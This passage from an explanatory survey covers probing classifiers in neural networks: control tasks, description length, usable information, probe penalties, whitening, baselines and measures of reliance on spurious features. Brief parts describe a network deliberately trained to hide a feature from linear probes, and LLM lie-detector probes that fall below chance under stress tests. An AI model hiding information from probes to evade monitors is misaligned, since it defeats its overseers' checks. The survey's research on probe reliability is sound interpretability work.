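| The same with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the 1,000-unit one adds 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't help. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units helped and hardly reduced accuracy on the real tags. Training on fewer sentences or choosing the right penalty on large weights also helped.

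Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, so some of the probe's accuracy there may come from memorising which words are usually nouns.

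A control task has to contain a pattern that carries over to new examples. If every photograph of a bird had its own random label, all probes would score 50% on new photographs, and selectivity would add no information beyond accuracy. Giving each species a random label would be a better control, because a probe for "waterbird" might work by recognising species. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses similar controls for position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat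 the shuffled control, by 0.26 to 0.28 in AUROC on average.

Leaving out the control can produce a false finding. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a 2026 study of six language models, a probe with a hidden layer put an object's correct colour among its top ten guesses 82–88% of the time. The same kind of probe scored 88–99% on the control labels, so the colour result is not good evidence that the models encode colour.

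But low selectivity doesn't show that the feature is missing. As Barez and colleagues put it, we then can't tell what the probe has exploited. Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising probes for memorising, since knowing a language involves a lot of memorising. They add that the ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which is a strange baseline for a probe.

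Another problem is that success on random labels can come partly from the representation, not just the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier. It scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested that it did the least learning of its own. The tags are random, but the representation still identifies the word, which is most of what the control task requires. Zhu and Rudzicz's derivation has the same problem, because it assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation.

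They also compared selectivity with a rival measure from Pimentel and colleagues, which degrades the representation instead of randomising the labels. They wrote that the two measures "highly agree" across more than 10,000 probe settings, but the rank correlations they report are between 0.09 and 0.16, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They point out that accuracy and log loss correlate about as weakly within each measure. This seems like a reason to distrust all of them for choosing a probe.

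Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, doubt that anyone can draw a sharp line between extracting a property and learning it. A probe with 64 hidden units could name the next word from BERT's representation of the current one 62% of the time, out of a vocabulary of 8,282, and the previous word 51% of the time. So a probe might learn some grammar for itself even when it is given one word's representation at a time, a setup researchers often use on the assumption that it keeps the probe from working out how words relate to each other. Kunz and Kuhlmann know of no theory that shows that a given probe is too weak to learn a given task.

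### Description length

Accuracy doesn't measure how much work the probe does. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include that work in the score. In their setup, Alice has the representations and the labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, because a label to which the probe assigns probability q takes only −log₂ q bits. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message must also include the bits needed to convey it.

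Their online code accounts for the probe's complexity indirectly. Alice sends Bob a small block of labels without using a probe. They both train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. A representation from which the probe learns quickly gives a shorter message than one from which it learns slowly, even if the probe eventually does equally well on both.

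Suppose there are 800 balanced binary labels, in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The first block takes 100 bits to encode with any representation. On the remaining blocks, the probe's loss is 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 bits per label with representation A, and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 with representation B. The total is 100 + 20 + 20 + 40 = 180 bits for A and 100 + 80 + 100 + 40 = 320 bits for B. Comparing only the fully trained probes would show no difference between the representations.

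Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution for the weights, and the further the trained weights depart from it, the more bits they take. Weights that don't need to be precise take few bits, and training removes units that take more bits than they save.

Both codes gave similar results on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. For ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, but the variational code was 85 kilobits long for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. Training cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

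The clearest case was ELMo's word embeddings, which don't yet include context. The probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), which wrongly suggests that the embeddings encode the random tags better. Code length put the two tasks in the right order, with a shorter code for the real tags (163 kilobits) than for the random ones (267 kilobits). Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of them, and code length in none.

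A code length grows with the number of labels, so it means little by itself. It is useful for comparing representations, or real and random labels, on the same examples. The probing error is still needed to measure how often a new head would be wrong.

### Information that a limited probe can use

Another way to define ease of extraction is to state in advance which probes are allowed. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), the allowed probes form a family V, such as all linear probes, and the usable information is

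I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

where H_V(T) is the lowest average log loss that any member of V can achieve without seeing the representation, and H_V(T|R) is the lowest it can achieve with it. If V contains every possible probe, this is ordinary mutual information. For one simple family of linear models, it reduces to R² multiplied by the variance of the feature.

Encryption shows why the choice of probe family matters. An encrypted message and its decrypted text contain the same information, since unlimited computing power could turn one into the other. But a reader with ordinary abilities can only use the information in the decrypted text, so decrypting creates usable information. A neural network does something similar when it turns pixels into a representation that lets a linear probe read the bird. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't break the rule that processing cannot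 add information, because the network only makes existing information easier to use.

As long as the family can match the feature's base rates, the usable information is I(T;R) minus the smallest KL any probe in the family can reach. In the worked example, if the probe with a loss of 0.4 bits is the best in its family, the usable information is 0.6 bits in both cases, so we don't need to know which case is true. In the noisy toy example, where the probing error was 16%, a linear probe can use about 0.49 bits, which is all the information the representation contains about the bird. If the representation is (b, bc), a linear probe can use 0 bits, while a probe that can multiply the coordinates can use 1 bit.

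Xu and colleagues prove that researchers can estimate this quantity reliably from samples if the family is simple enough. For a bounded linear family, quadrupling the number of examples halves the guaranteed bound on the estimation error. Researchers still have to choose the family, and the answer to how much a representation encodes depends on that choice.

### What a linear probe cannot see

A linear probe can completely miss a feature, as a 2026 puzzle for people learning AI safety shows. The puzzle provides a small text classifier that detects eight properties of a sentence, such as whether it mentions food or a country, each with more than 95% accuracy. At one hidden layer with 64 units, linear probes for seven of the properties have an AUROC of at least 0.995. The linear probe for countries scores 0.487, no better than guessing, but a probe with one hidden layer scores 0.987.

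The network stores both properties along one direction. The sign of a sentence's position along it shows whether the sentence mentions food, and the distance from zero shows whether it mentions a country. Schematically:

| The sentence mentions | Position along the direction |
|---|---|
| Neither | −3 |
| A country | −1 |
| Food and a country | +1 |
| Food | +3 |

Countries are in the middle, so a higher position doesn't make a country more or less likely overall. The best linear probe under log loss therefore gives this direction a weight of zero and does no better than chance. A threshold at −2 would get three of the four rows right, but fitting by log loss won't find it. Squaring the position gives 1 or 9, and any threshold between those values separates countries from the rest. In the actual network, the squared position along the food direction predicted countries with an AUROC of 0.976.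 Food and countries were statistically independent in the data, so a correlation between them can't explain this result.

Someone designed that puzzle to have a hidden feature, so it doesn't show how often networks store features this way. A solver then trained a network to detect countries while hiding them from a linear probe. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.519 and a nonlinear one reached 0.974, so it is possible to deliberately train a network to hide a feature from linear probes.

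Networks also develop nonlinear encodings on their own. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists days of the week and months arranged in circles, numbers arranged in spirals, and a recurrent network that stored a word's position in concentric layers. A linear probe with a separate score for each month can still identify every month on a circle, because a straight line can separate any one month from the other eleven. But no straight line separates the odd months from the even ones, so whether an encoding counts as linear depends on the probe's task.

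A linear probe is often enough. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) compared linear probes with probes that had 256 hidden units at 19 layers of speech-processing models. The larger probe's accuracy ranged from 4.1 points below the linear probe's to 0.4 points above it, and was 1.0 point lower on average. A larger probe can express more, but it can still do worse when data is limited. *DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) found that a linear classifier could perfectly fit the parts of speech in the training data for four of five language-model representations, and reached 99.97% accuracy on the fifth.

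### Penalties hide small features

The usual penalty on large weights also limits the probe, and it can raise the error for features that the network stores at a small scale. In the noisy toy example, φ = (b, 0.1c + ε), the bird signal and its noise are both about a tenth the size of the background. Suppose we fit a least-squares probe for the bird with a penalty of λ(w₁² + w₂²), where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on the two coordinates. Suppose also that bird and background agree in 55% of the training images.

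| Penalty λ | Probing error, bird signal and noise 0.1 | Probing error, bird signal and noise 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 16% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% |

The bird has the same signal-to-noise ratio in both columns. But a signal ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect, which makes the penalty a hundred times larger. The background is large, so the probe can use its weak correlation with the bird while adding little to the penalty. As λ grows, the probe's weight shifts from the bird to the background.

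If the training data were perfectly balanced, the error would stay at 16% for any λ, because the background would get no weight and shrinking the only remaining weight doesn't change the sign of the score. But a real representation contains hundreds of other large signals, such as pose and lighting, that nobody has balanced. With 100 training examples, chance alone typically gives each of them a correlation of around 0.1 with the bird, which is the size of the imbalance in the table.

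The usual remedy is to standardise each coordinate, dividing it by its standard deviation. *Heard but Not Heeded* does this using the training data only. In the toy example, standardising brings the error back to 16%, even at λ = 1, but it fails if the network mixes the two signals. If the representation contained their sum and difference instead, both coordinates would already be about the same size, so standardising would leave the error at λ = 1 at about 50%.

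The scale of a coordinate is partly arbitrary, because if we multiply the second coordinate by ten and divide the head's weight on it by ten, the classifier makes exactly the same decisions. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove a general version of this in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. Under mild conditions, if two networks with linear heads give the same scores on every input, their last-layer representations differ only by an invertible linear map, plus a shift if the heads have biases. They argue that a family of probes should therefore be able to produce the same predictions after any such change. Unpenalised linear probes can, but the table shows that penalised ones can't.

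Lee and Kondor show that polynomials up to a fixed degree are the only families that pass this test, among those with a finite number of adjustable coefficients in which any weighted sum of two probes is also a probe. Linear probes are degree 1. Degree 2 adds squares and products of coordinates, which is enough to read the country in the puzzle and the bird in (b, bc). But a full degree-2 probe on 512 numbers has 131,841 coefficients, while a linear probe has 513. Lee and Kondor used a smaller version that adds a single product of two weighted sums to a linear probe. On a test of agreement between words, its AUROC was 17 to 20 points higher than that of linear probes across several sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models.

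### Matching the probe to the claim

The best probe depends on what the researcher wants to claim. To support the claim that a new linear head could use the feature, the probe should be linear and have the same penalty and preprocessing as that head. If the penalty keeps the probe from using a small feature, it will also keep the new head from using it, so the higher error that results is the correct one.

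Testing a claim that nobody can recover a feature requires the strongest probes available, trained on as much data as possible. Selectivity doesn't matter here, because if an attacker's probe recovers a patient's diagnosis from a scan, the patient is exposed however complex the probe was. Several training runs are also necessary, since Zhou and Srikumar saw the accuracy of the same classifier vary by as much as 8 points between runs. Even then, the result applies only to the probes tested.

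The hardest claim to support is that the network, not the probe, computed the feature. Low error is better evidence for this claim when the probe is linear than when it is large, especially if a control task rules out the obvious shortcuts and the same probe does badly on an untrained network. The probe should also need few examples, which the online code measures. None of this proves the claim, because Kunz and Kuhlmann's continuum has no agreed dividing line, but low error from a large probe with no control barely supports it.

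When comparing layers or networks, it is safer to report both a linear and a nonlinear probe. If both improve from one layer to the next, the feature has probably become easier to extract. If only the linear probe improves, the network may have rearranged information that the nonlinear probe could already extract. In the puzzle, a linear probe alone would have suggested that the hidden layer had lost the information about countries, even though the network went on to detect them with more than 95% accuracy.

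## When the probe reads a different feature

Balancing a dataset removes only the correlations that someone has labelled. Suppose a researcher has balanced Waterbirds for background, but photographers tend to stand further from waterbirds, so a bird's size in the picture predicts its type correctly 80% of the time. A probe that reads only size then has a probing error of 20%. Held-out images and more data won't expose the problem, because they contain the same correlation. The 20% is a correct error rate, but it isn't evidence that the representation encodes bird type.

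Two probes with the same error can also read different features. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, tested probes on two language models with four pairs of a target feature and a nuisance feature, such as occupation and gender in biographies, or sentiment and negation in Amazon reviews. Equally accurate probes could depend on the nuisance to different degrees. Klein measured this dependence by comparing the probes' scores on texts with the same target value but different nuisance values. Klein also edited texts to change only the nuisance, used two language models to filter out bad edits, and compared the effect on the scores with that of placebo edits.

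The probe's training data mattered more than any natural link between the features. In ordinary reviews, negation is associated with negative sentiment and first-person writing is unrelated to sentiment, yet the probes picked up first-person writing at least as much as negation. Training on decorrelated data removed the systematic effect, but researchers can only do this if they know about the nuisance feature.

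A good score on a lie-detection probe can be misleading. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested whether probes from earlier work ranked answers that agree with the model's own beliefs above answers that contradict them, and most had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94. In a further test that separated truth from compliance, all the earlier probes fell below chance, except one that had already failed the first test. A probe that had only lost the signal would have scored around 0.5. A score below 0.5 means that the probe was still ranking the answers by some feature, which was now inversely related to the correct ranking.

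### A horse probe that never saw a horse

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes on a standard image network, ResNet-50, to detect 148 kinds of object. Each probe had 50 training images with the object and 50 without. To see how far correlates alone could take a probe, they then built deliberately misaligned versions. For horses, the procedure was:

1. Train an ordinary horse probe.
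2. Run it on images without horses until it has wrongly detected a horse in 50 of them.
3. Train a second probe to tell those 50 images from other images without horses.
4. Test the second probe on real horses.

The second kind of probe had an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary kind, even though its training data did not include the object it was supposed to detect. The two probes' weights also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). For comparison, the probes for sinks and toilets had a similarity of 0.44.

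Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations. That may be right, but this experiment is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because some of the 74% could come from a selection effect. Suppose a probe correctly reads only the second coordinate of the noisy toy representation, φ = (b, 0.1c + ε). Its false positives are landbirds whose noise pushed that coordinate above zero. A second probe, trained to distinguish these from other landbirds, would also read the second coordinate and put its threshold near zero. It would err about 16% of the time on real birds, just like the first probe, even though it was trained without waterbirds and uses no correlate.

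Changing the background is a more direct test. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random images that didn't contain the object, and called the accuracy on these altered images "hard accuracy". They also computed a segmentation score, the share of the positive evidence for the object that comes from inside its outline.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
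|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 |
| Ordinary, same weights at every position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 |
| Difference between the two class averages | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 |
| Trained on object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 |
| Trained on outlines, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 |

Guessing would score 50%, so the ordinary probe lost most of its advantage over chance when the background was no longer useful. The probes trained on outlines lost much less, but their advantage was smaller to begin with. Using the same weights at every position improved results on nearly every measure, probably because it leaves the probe fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training images.

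None of the ten methods compared had a hard accuracy above 61%. Pasted images look odd, so part of the drop may come from the network processing them poorly rather than from the probe. The segmentation score has a similar weakness. In a late layer, the activations at one position depend on a large part of the image, so evidence from outside the outline can still be evidence about the horse.

Their third kind of metric, augmentation robustness, measures how much a probe's score changes when someone flips an image, removes its colour, adds noise or replaces its background. If Δ is the change in the activations and v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the robustness is 1 minus the average of |v·Δ|/‖Δ‖. Every method scored above 0.9, but a high score means little by itself. The activations have tens of thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular,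 so a probe with random weights would score above 0.99.

Pictures were more useful for identifying the correlate a probe had picked up. Multiplying each activation by its weight and summing the products at each position gives a map of where the evidence comes from. The map for cars often highlighted wheels and road. The map for buildings highlighted the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. A researcher who sees this can build a test set of buildings without visible sky, which the accuracy alone would give no reason to do.

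### Whitening

A probe is more likely to read a correlate if its signal is large. In the previous section, a penalty on large weights shifted a probe from the bird to the background because the background signal was larger. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that this bias toward larger signals remains even as the penalty shrinks to zero, if the probe can fit its training data perfectly.

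In that case many sets of weights fit the data. Training converges to the direction of the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A large signal needs only a small weight to reach 1, so it has an advantage. To see how big the advantage is, split the activations into uncorrelated directions, and let λₖ be the variance along direction k. Let vₖ be the probe's weight on that direction after rescaling it to a variance of 1. The size of the original weights is then

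‖w‖² = Σ vₖ²/λₖ

In the noisy toy representation, the background has a variance of 1 and the bird coordinate has a variance of 0.02. The penalty for relying on the bird is therefore 50 times the penalty for relying on the background to the same degree.

Whitening removes this difference. It subtracts the mean from the activations, rotates them so that the new coordinates are uncorrelated, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Every λₖ is then 1. Standardising skips the rotation, which is why it failed in the previous section when the network stored the sum and difference of the two signals. With whitening, the toy probe's error stays at 16% at any penalty, whether or not the signals are mixed, because the penalty shrinks all the weights of a least-squares probe by the same factor.

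Holstege and colleagues prove a theorem about a similar artificial dataset with a core feature, a spurious feature that agrees with the label most of the time, and more pure-noise coordinates than training examples. As the dataset grows, the whitened probe's weights on the core and spurious features approach those that ordinary least squares would find with unlimited data and no noise coordinates. The scale of the spurious feature doesn't affect its influence on the score, because doubling the scale halves the weight.

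Whitening removes the advantage a spurious feature gets from being large, but the feature keeps some influence because it still helps predict the label. In the formulas, the amount depends on how noisy the features are and how strongly the spurious one is correlated with the label. Suppose the spurious feature and the label agree 90% of the time. If the standard deviation of the noise is a tenth of the signal, the spurious feature has about 2% of the core feature's influence. If the noise is as large as the signal, the spurious feature has about 59%.

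The gains from whitening varied on real data. Holstege and colleagues fitted probes to the correlated training sets of three benchmarks, balancing only the classes. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardising, which lowered accuracy. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the correlate is gender. The difference wasn't significant on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another and the correlate is the presence of words such as "not".

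On MultiNLI, the probe did rely on smaller signals after whitening, but the result suggests these weren't any better because negation may not be a particularly large signal and is sometimes needed to get the answer right. Whitening can also inflate noise when the number of dimensions is close to the number of examples, because it divides by the measured variance, which is then almost zero in some directions. Holstege and colleagues therefore adjust the estimated variances before dividing.

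Whitening also helped last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, but made no significant difference on the other two benchmarks. It doesn't replace balanced data, but it needs no extra labels and little computation, so it is worth trying against unidentified correlates. A whitened linear probe is still linear in the original activations, so its error is a fair measure of linear decodability. That error may, though, underestimate the error of a new head fitted with a penalty and without whitening.

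### What to compare the error with

A probing error of 36% on ten equally common emotions sounds like strong evidence of encoding, given that guessing would err 90% of the time. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports this result for a language model, along with several baselines that make it less striking:

| What the classifier reads | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 90.0% |
| Activations, with shuffled training labels | 89.4% |
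| Weighted word counts | 45.4% |
| Token embeddings, before any layer has processed them | 45.5% |
| Activations at layer 11 | 36.4% |

The probe beats guessing by 53.6 points but beats a word-count baseline by only 9, so word counts alone are enough to achieve most of its gain over guessing.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it is more accurate than both always guessing the most common class and a classifier that reads the prompt's text. This rule is sensible for claims about what the model has worked out, but too strict for claims about encoding. If a bag-of-words classifier can identify a text's topic, a probe that does the same is weak evidence that the model worked the topic out, but the representation may still encode the topic, and an attacker could then read it there.

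Baselines can also be too weak. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a language model is sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. The probe was first compared with the kinds of baselines that probing studies usually choose. Its AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a word-count classifier and 0.16 higher than that of a classifier reading the model's written reasoning. Against a predictor based on how uncertain the model was about its answer, the lead shrank to 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. Adding the activations to a model that combined the other predictors raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for this gain also just included zero.

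A harder test set makes the comparison more informative. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probes language models for the capabilities that a query requires, classified along three axes, and includes 220 queries with deliberately misleading surface cues. On these queries, the probes of Llama 3.1 8B got all three axes right 60% of the time, compared with 36–39% for three classifiers that read only the text, including one using sentence embeddings from another network. This gap is better evidence than a large lead over chance, but it rules out only the cues that the three classifiers could use.

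An untrained network is a useful baseline for whether training made a feature easier to read, because random weights already preserve a lot of information. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct each layer's input from its output. They then gave the layer random weights and measured again. In 10 of 13 trained image networks, the trained weights preserved less of the input on average than the random ones. Without this comparison, a high reconstruction score could easily have been mistaken for an effect of training.

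Training a probe on shuffled labels tests the probing procedure. If the probe beats chance on new examples, information is leaking between the training and test sets, or the score is faulty. Spiridonov and colleagues ran this control on decoders with a hidden layer and got an average R² of 0.11 to 0.12, when a useless decoder should score about zero. They report that these decoders did not stay within the limits they had set in advance. Their main results use the linear decoder instead.

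Shuffling the labels can't show whether a probe reads the bird's type or a correlate such as its size. It breaks the labels' link to both, so a probe that reads size will still pass. *Excess Separability* (2026), which concerns probes that detect whether a model has trained on a benchmark, therefore calls for two controls: a randomised-label task and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of test items.

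### What the representation adds

Subtracting a baseline's score from the probe's works if the representation contains everything the baseline does and possibly more, but it misleads when the two contain different parts of the feature.

Suppose we want to know whether each word is a noun or a verb, and nouns and verbs are equally common. For 90% of the words, the word alone determines the answer. The other 10%, such as "run", can be either. The baseline is the word's identity, and the representation encodes only what the context reveals about the ambiguous words.

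| What the probe reads | Error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Word identity | 5% | 0.1 bits |
| Representation | 45% | 0.9 bits |
| Both | 0% | 0 bits |

Adding the representation to the baseline removes every remaining mistake, so the representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks. Subtracting their errors still makes it look worse than useless, because its own error is 40 points higher than the baseline's.

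Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed measuring this improvement directly. They train one probe on the baseline B alone and another on B and the representation R side by side, and compare the losses:

I_V(R→T | B) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B, R)

This extends the usable information from the previous section, where H_V is the lowest log loss the allowed probes can reach. In the example, the answer is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 bits, while subtracting the separate scores gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 bits. The true value can't be negative if the probe can ignore R, but an estimate from limited data can be.

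Hewitt and colleagues used the method on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to find out where part-of-speech information goes in the later layers. The baseline was layer 0, which represents each word without its context.

| Layer | Log loss alone | Log loss with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.336 | 0.335 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 0.108 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 |

When the probe reads one layer at a time, layer 12 is clearly worse than layer 4, by 0.044 bits, so the network seems to lose part-of-speech information as it goes deeper. When the probe also reads layer 0, the gap shrinks to 0.007 bits. The later layers mostly lose information that the word itself already reveals, and they keep nearly all of what the context adds. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on layer 0 did not change the pattern.

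The method controls only for the baseline the researcher supplies. If the baseline contains only the background, a probe could still read the bird's size. A flexible probe can also make the representation appear to encode a feature that it doesn't encode by itself. If the baseline is b and the representation is bc, a probe that multiplies them recovers the bird perfectly, although bc alone contains no information about the bird on balanced data.

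### Predicting the activations from the features

Probing errors for different features are hard to compare, even when each has a good baseline. In the original, noiseless toy representation, φ = (b, 0.1c), a probe can read both the bird and the background with 0% error, even though the background accounts for 99% of the variance in the activations and the bird for 1%.

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) measure this with an Encoding Probe, which predicts the activations from a set of features, the reverse of an ordinary probe. They fit a penalised linear regression with all the features, then remove one feature, refit, and record how much the unexplained variance increases. The increase measures what that feature contributes beyond the others. In the toy representation, removing the background would raise the unexplained variance from 0% to 99%, while removing only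 the bird would raise it from 0% to 1%.

Their main example is wav2vec2, a network that learns from recordings of speech. At the best layer for each, an ordinary linear probe identified the speaker with a balanced accuracy of 94.5% and the phone, meaning the individual speech sound, with 70.3%. The Encoding Probe gave the opposite ranking. At every layer, removing either the phonetic features or acoustic features such as pitch hurt the reconstruction more than removing the speaker did. The same was true of a version of the network trained further to transcribe speech, where the speaker contributed even less.

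The ranking changed when Shen and colleagues trained the network to identify speakers. In its top layers, removing the speaker left almost all of the variance unexplained, while removing the phonetic features made hardly any difference. An ordinary probe could still identify phones from those layers better than chance, so a feature can be readable even when it occupies a tiny part of the representation.

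The method was also used to check whether probes for syntax merely recognise words. In BERT and two versions of wav2vec2, removing the syntactic features from the regression left more variance unexplained, even with the word embeddings still included. So the representations contain some syntax that those embeddings don't supply, although the embeddings contributed more.

How much a feature contributes depends partly on how the researcher represents it. Shen and colleagues used 100 numbers for each word but only 25 for the acoustics. When they compressed the word embeddings to 25 numbers, the embeddings kept about 57% of their contribution, and when they compressed them to 10, about 29%. They therefore trust comparisons of one feature across networks more than rankings of different features. Removing a feature also leaves the regression with fewer inputs, but this doesn't explain the main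 results, because the unexplained variance rose by nearly as much when they kept the inputs and shuffled the feature's values among the examples.

Correlated features complicate the ranking too. If two features predict the same part of the activations, removing either one changes little because the other still predicts that part, so Shen and colleagues also removed features in pairs. The regression is linear, so it may miss features that the network encodes nonlinearly.

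The variance depends on the scale of the activations, which is partly arbitrary. Rescaling the second toy coordinate by ten, as in the previous section, doesn't change the classifier's decisions but raises the bird's share of the variance from 1% to 50%. So neither a large share of the variance nor a low probing error shows that the classifier relies on a feature. Shen and colleagues also point out that their method is observational. It finds associations between features and activations, without changing either to see how the network responds.

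## Measuring how much the classifier relies on the feature

A researcher can measure reliance by changing the feature in the input or the representation and counting how many of the classifier's decisions change, or by calculating the effect of such a change from the weights of the classifier's head. These methods often give different results, so researchers should state which one they used when they report reliance, just as they should state which probe they used when they report encoding.

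### Comparing groups of examples

The easiest method needs no new data. The researcher groups the test examples by whether the spurious feature agrees with the label, then compares the classifier's accuracy on the two groups. A bird classifier that ignores backgrounds should do about equally well on both.

It may not do exactly as well, since the unusual images could be harder for other reasons. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, allow for this by comparing the classifier with a "clean" one that doesn't use the spurious feature. They train the clean one on examples that all have the same value of that feature, such as birds over water only. Their spuriousness score is

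score = |1 − A/A*|

where A is the classifier's accuracy on the examples that break the correlation and A* is the clean classifier's accuracy on the same examples. If A is 60% and A* is 90%, the score is 0.33.

The clean classifier trains on less data, which can lower A*. If A* is 80% and the classifier under test gets 90%, the score is 0.125, because the absolute value makes doing better than the clean classifier count as reliance. Reporting both accuracies with the score is safer.

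### Redrawing the core feature

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, make the core feature uninformative instead. Take an example with label g, core feature x and spurious feature y. Replace x with x̃, a core feature drawn at random from the same distribution, and run the model f on the result. In their illustration, a truck takes the place of a boat while the boat's blue background stays. Their measure is the covariance between the output for the altered image and the label of the original one:

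C = Cov(f(x̃, y), g)

The truck carries no information about whether the original image showed a boat, so the output can depend on the original label only through the background. If the model does not use the background, C is zero.

In the toy example from the first section, where the representation is (b, 0.1c) and the decision always equals the background b, C is the covariance of b and the bird c. If they agree in 95% of images, C is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. On balanced data C would be zero, although the classifier would rely on the background just as much. This measure therefore needs correlated data, unlike a probing error, which needs balanced data. Its size depends on the strength of the correlation as well as on the reliance. For a two-valued spurious feature, dividing C by the covariance of feature and label removes the effect of the correlation. The result, 1 in the toy example, is half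 the average change in output when the background changes from land to water.

Bombari and Mondelli also use C to derive a lower bound on the error on data where the core and spurious features are independent. If outputs and labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). For C = 0.9, the bound is 1.13, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero.

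Error on ordinary test data doesn't show whether a model relies on the spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli study linear regression where the label depends only on the core feature and noise. C is zero on average without a penalty on large weights and positive with one. The penalty with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in a range where C is still rising, so someone who tunes the penalty to minimize that error will end up with a model that relies on the spurious feature.

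### Comparing with an optimal classifier

Some reliance on a spurious feature can be justified when the core feature is noisy. If a bird is half hidden in the reeds, for example, the background is useful evidence. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues therefore measure a classifier's reliance relative to that of an optimal classifier.

They generate each example from two hidden numbers, z_c for the core feature and z_s for the spurious one (the "shortcut"). The sign of each number matches the label in a chosen share of examples. After training, they run the classifier on a grid of 900 points that covers all combinations of z_s and z_c evenly, and compute

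reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(z_c)| )

where n is the number of points and ŷ is the decision, which has to be coded as 0 or 1 for the formula to give their stated range. A classifier that follows only the shortcut scores 1, and one that follows only the core feature scores −1. The shortcut bias is the classifier's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

Suppose the core feature matches the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, with the covariance of 0.6 that Hermann and colleagues use. The optimal classifier then puts about 2.5 times as much weight on the core feature as on the shortcut, and its reliance is about −0.67. A classifier that follows both features equally has a reliance of zero but a shortcut bias of 0.67.

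The method only works if the researcher knows how the data were generated. Real photographs can't be arranged on a grid of latent values, so for images based on Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues went back to comparing accuracy when bird and background agree with accuracy when they disagree. They still used the optimal classifier as a reference, and found that the trained networks were far more sensitive to how well the background predicted the bird.

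### Swapping or suppressing a feature

The most direct method is to swap one feature and keep everything else the same. Kumar and colleagues could do this with artificial text, in a task where the classifier had to detect whether a sentence contained a number word. They made sentences with number words longer, so that length became a spurious feature. They then measured reliance by changing a sentence's length and recording the change in the predicted probability. This measure correlated at 0.83 with their spuriousness score, which gives some support for using the score where swaps are impossible.

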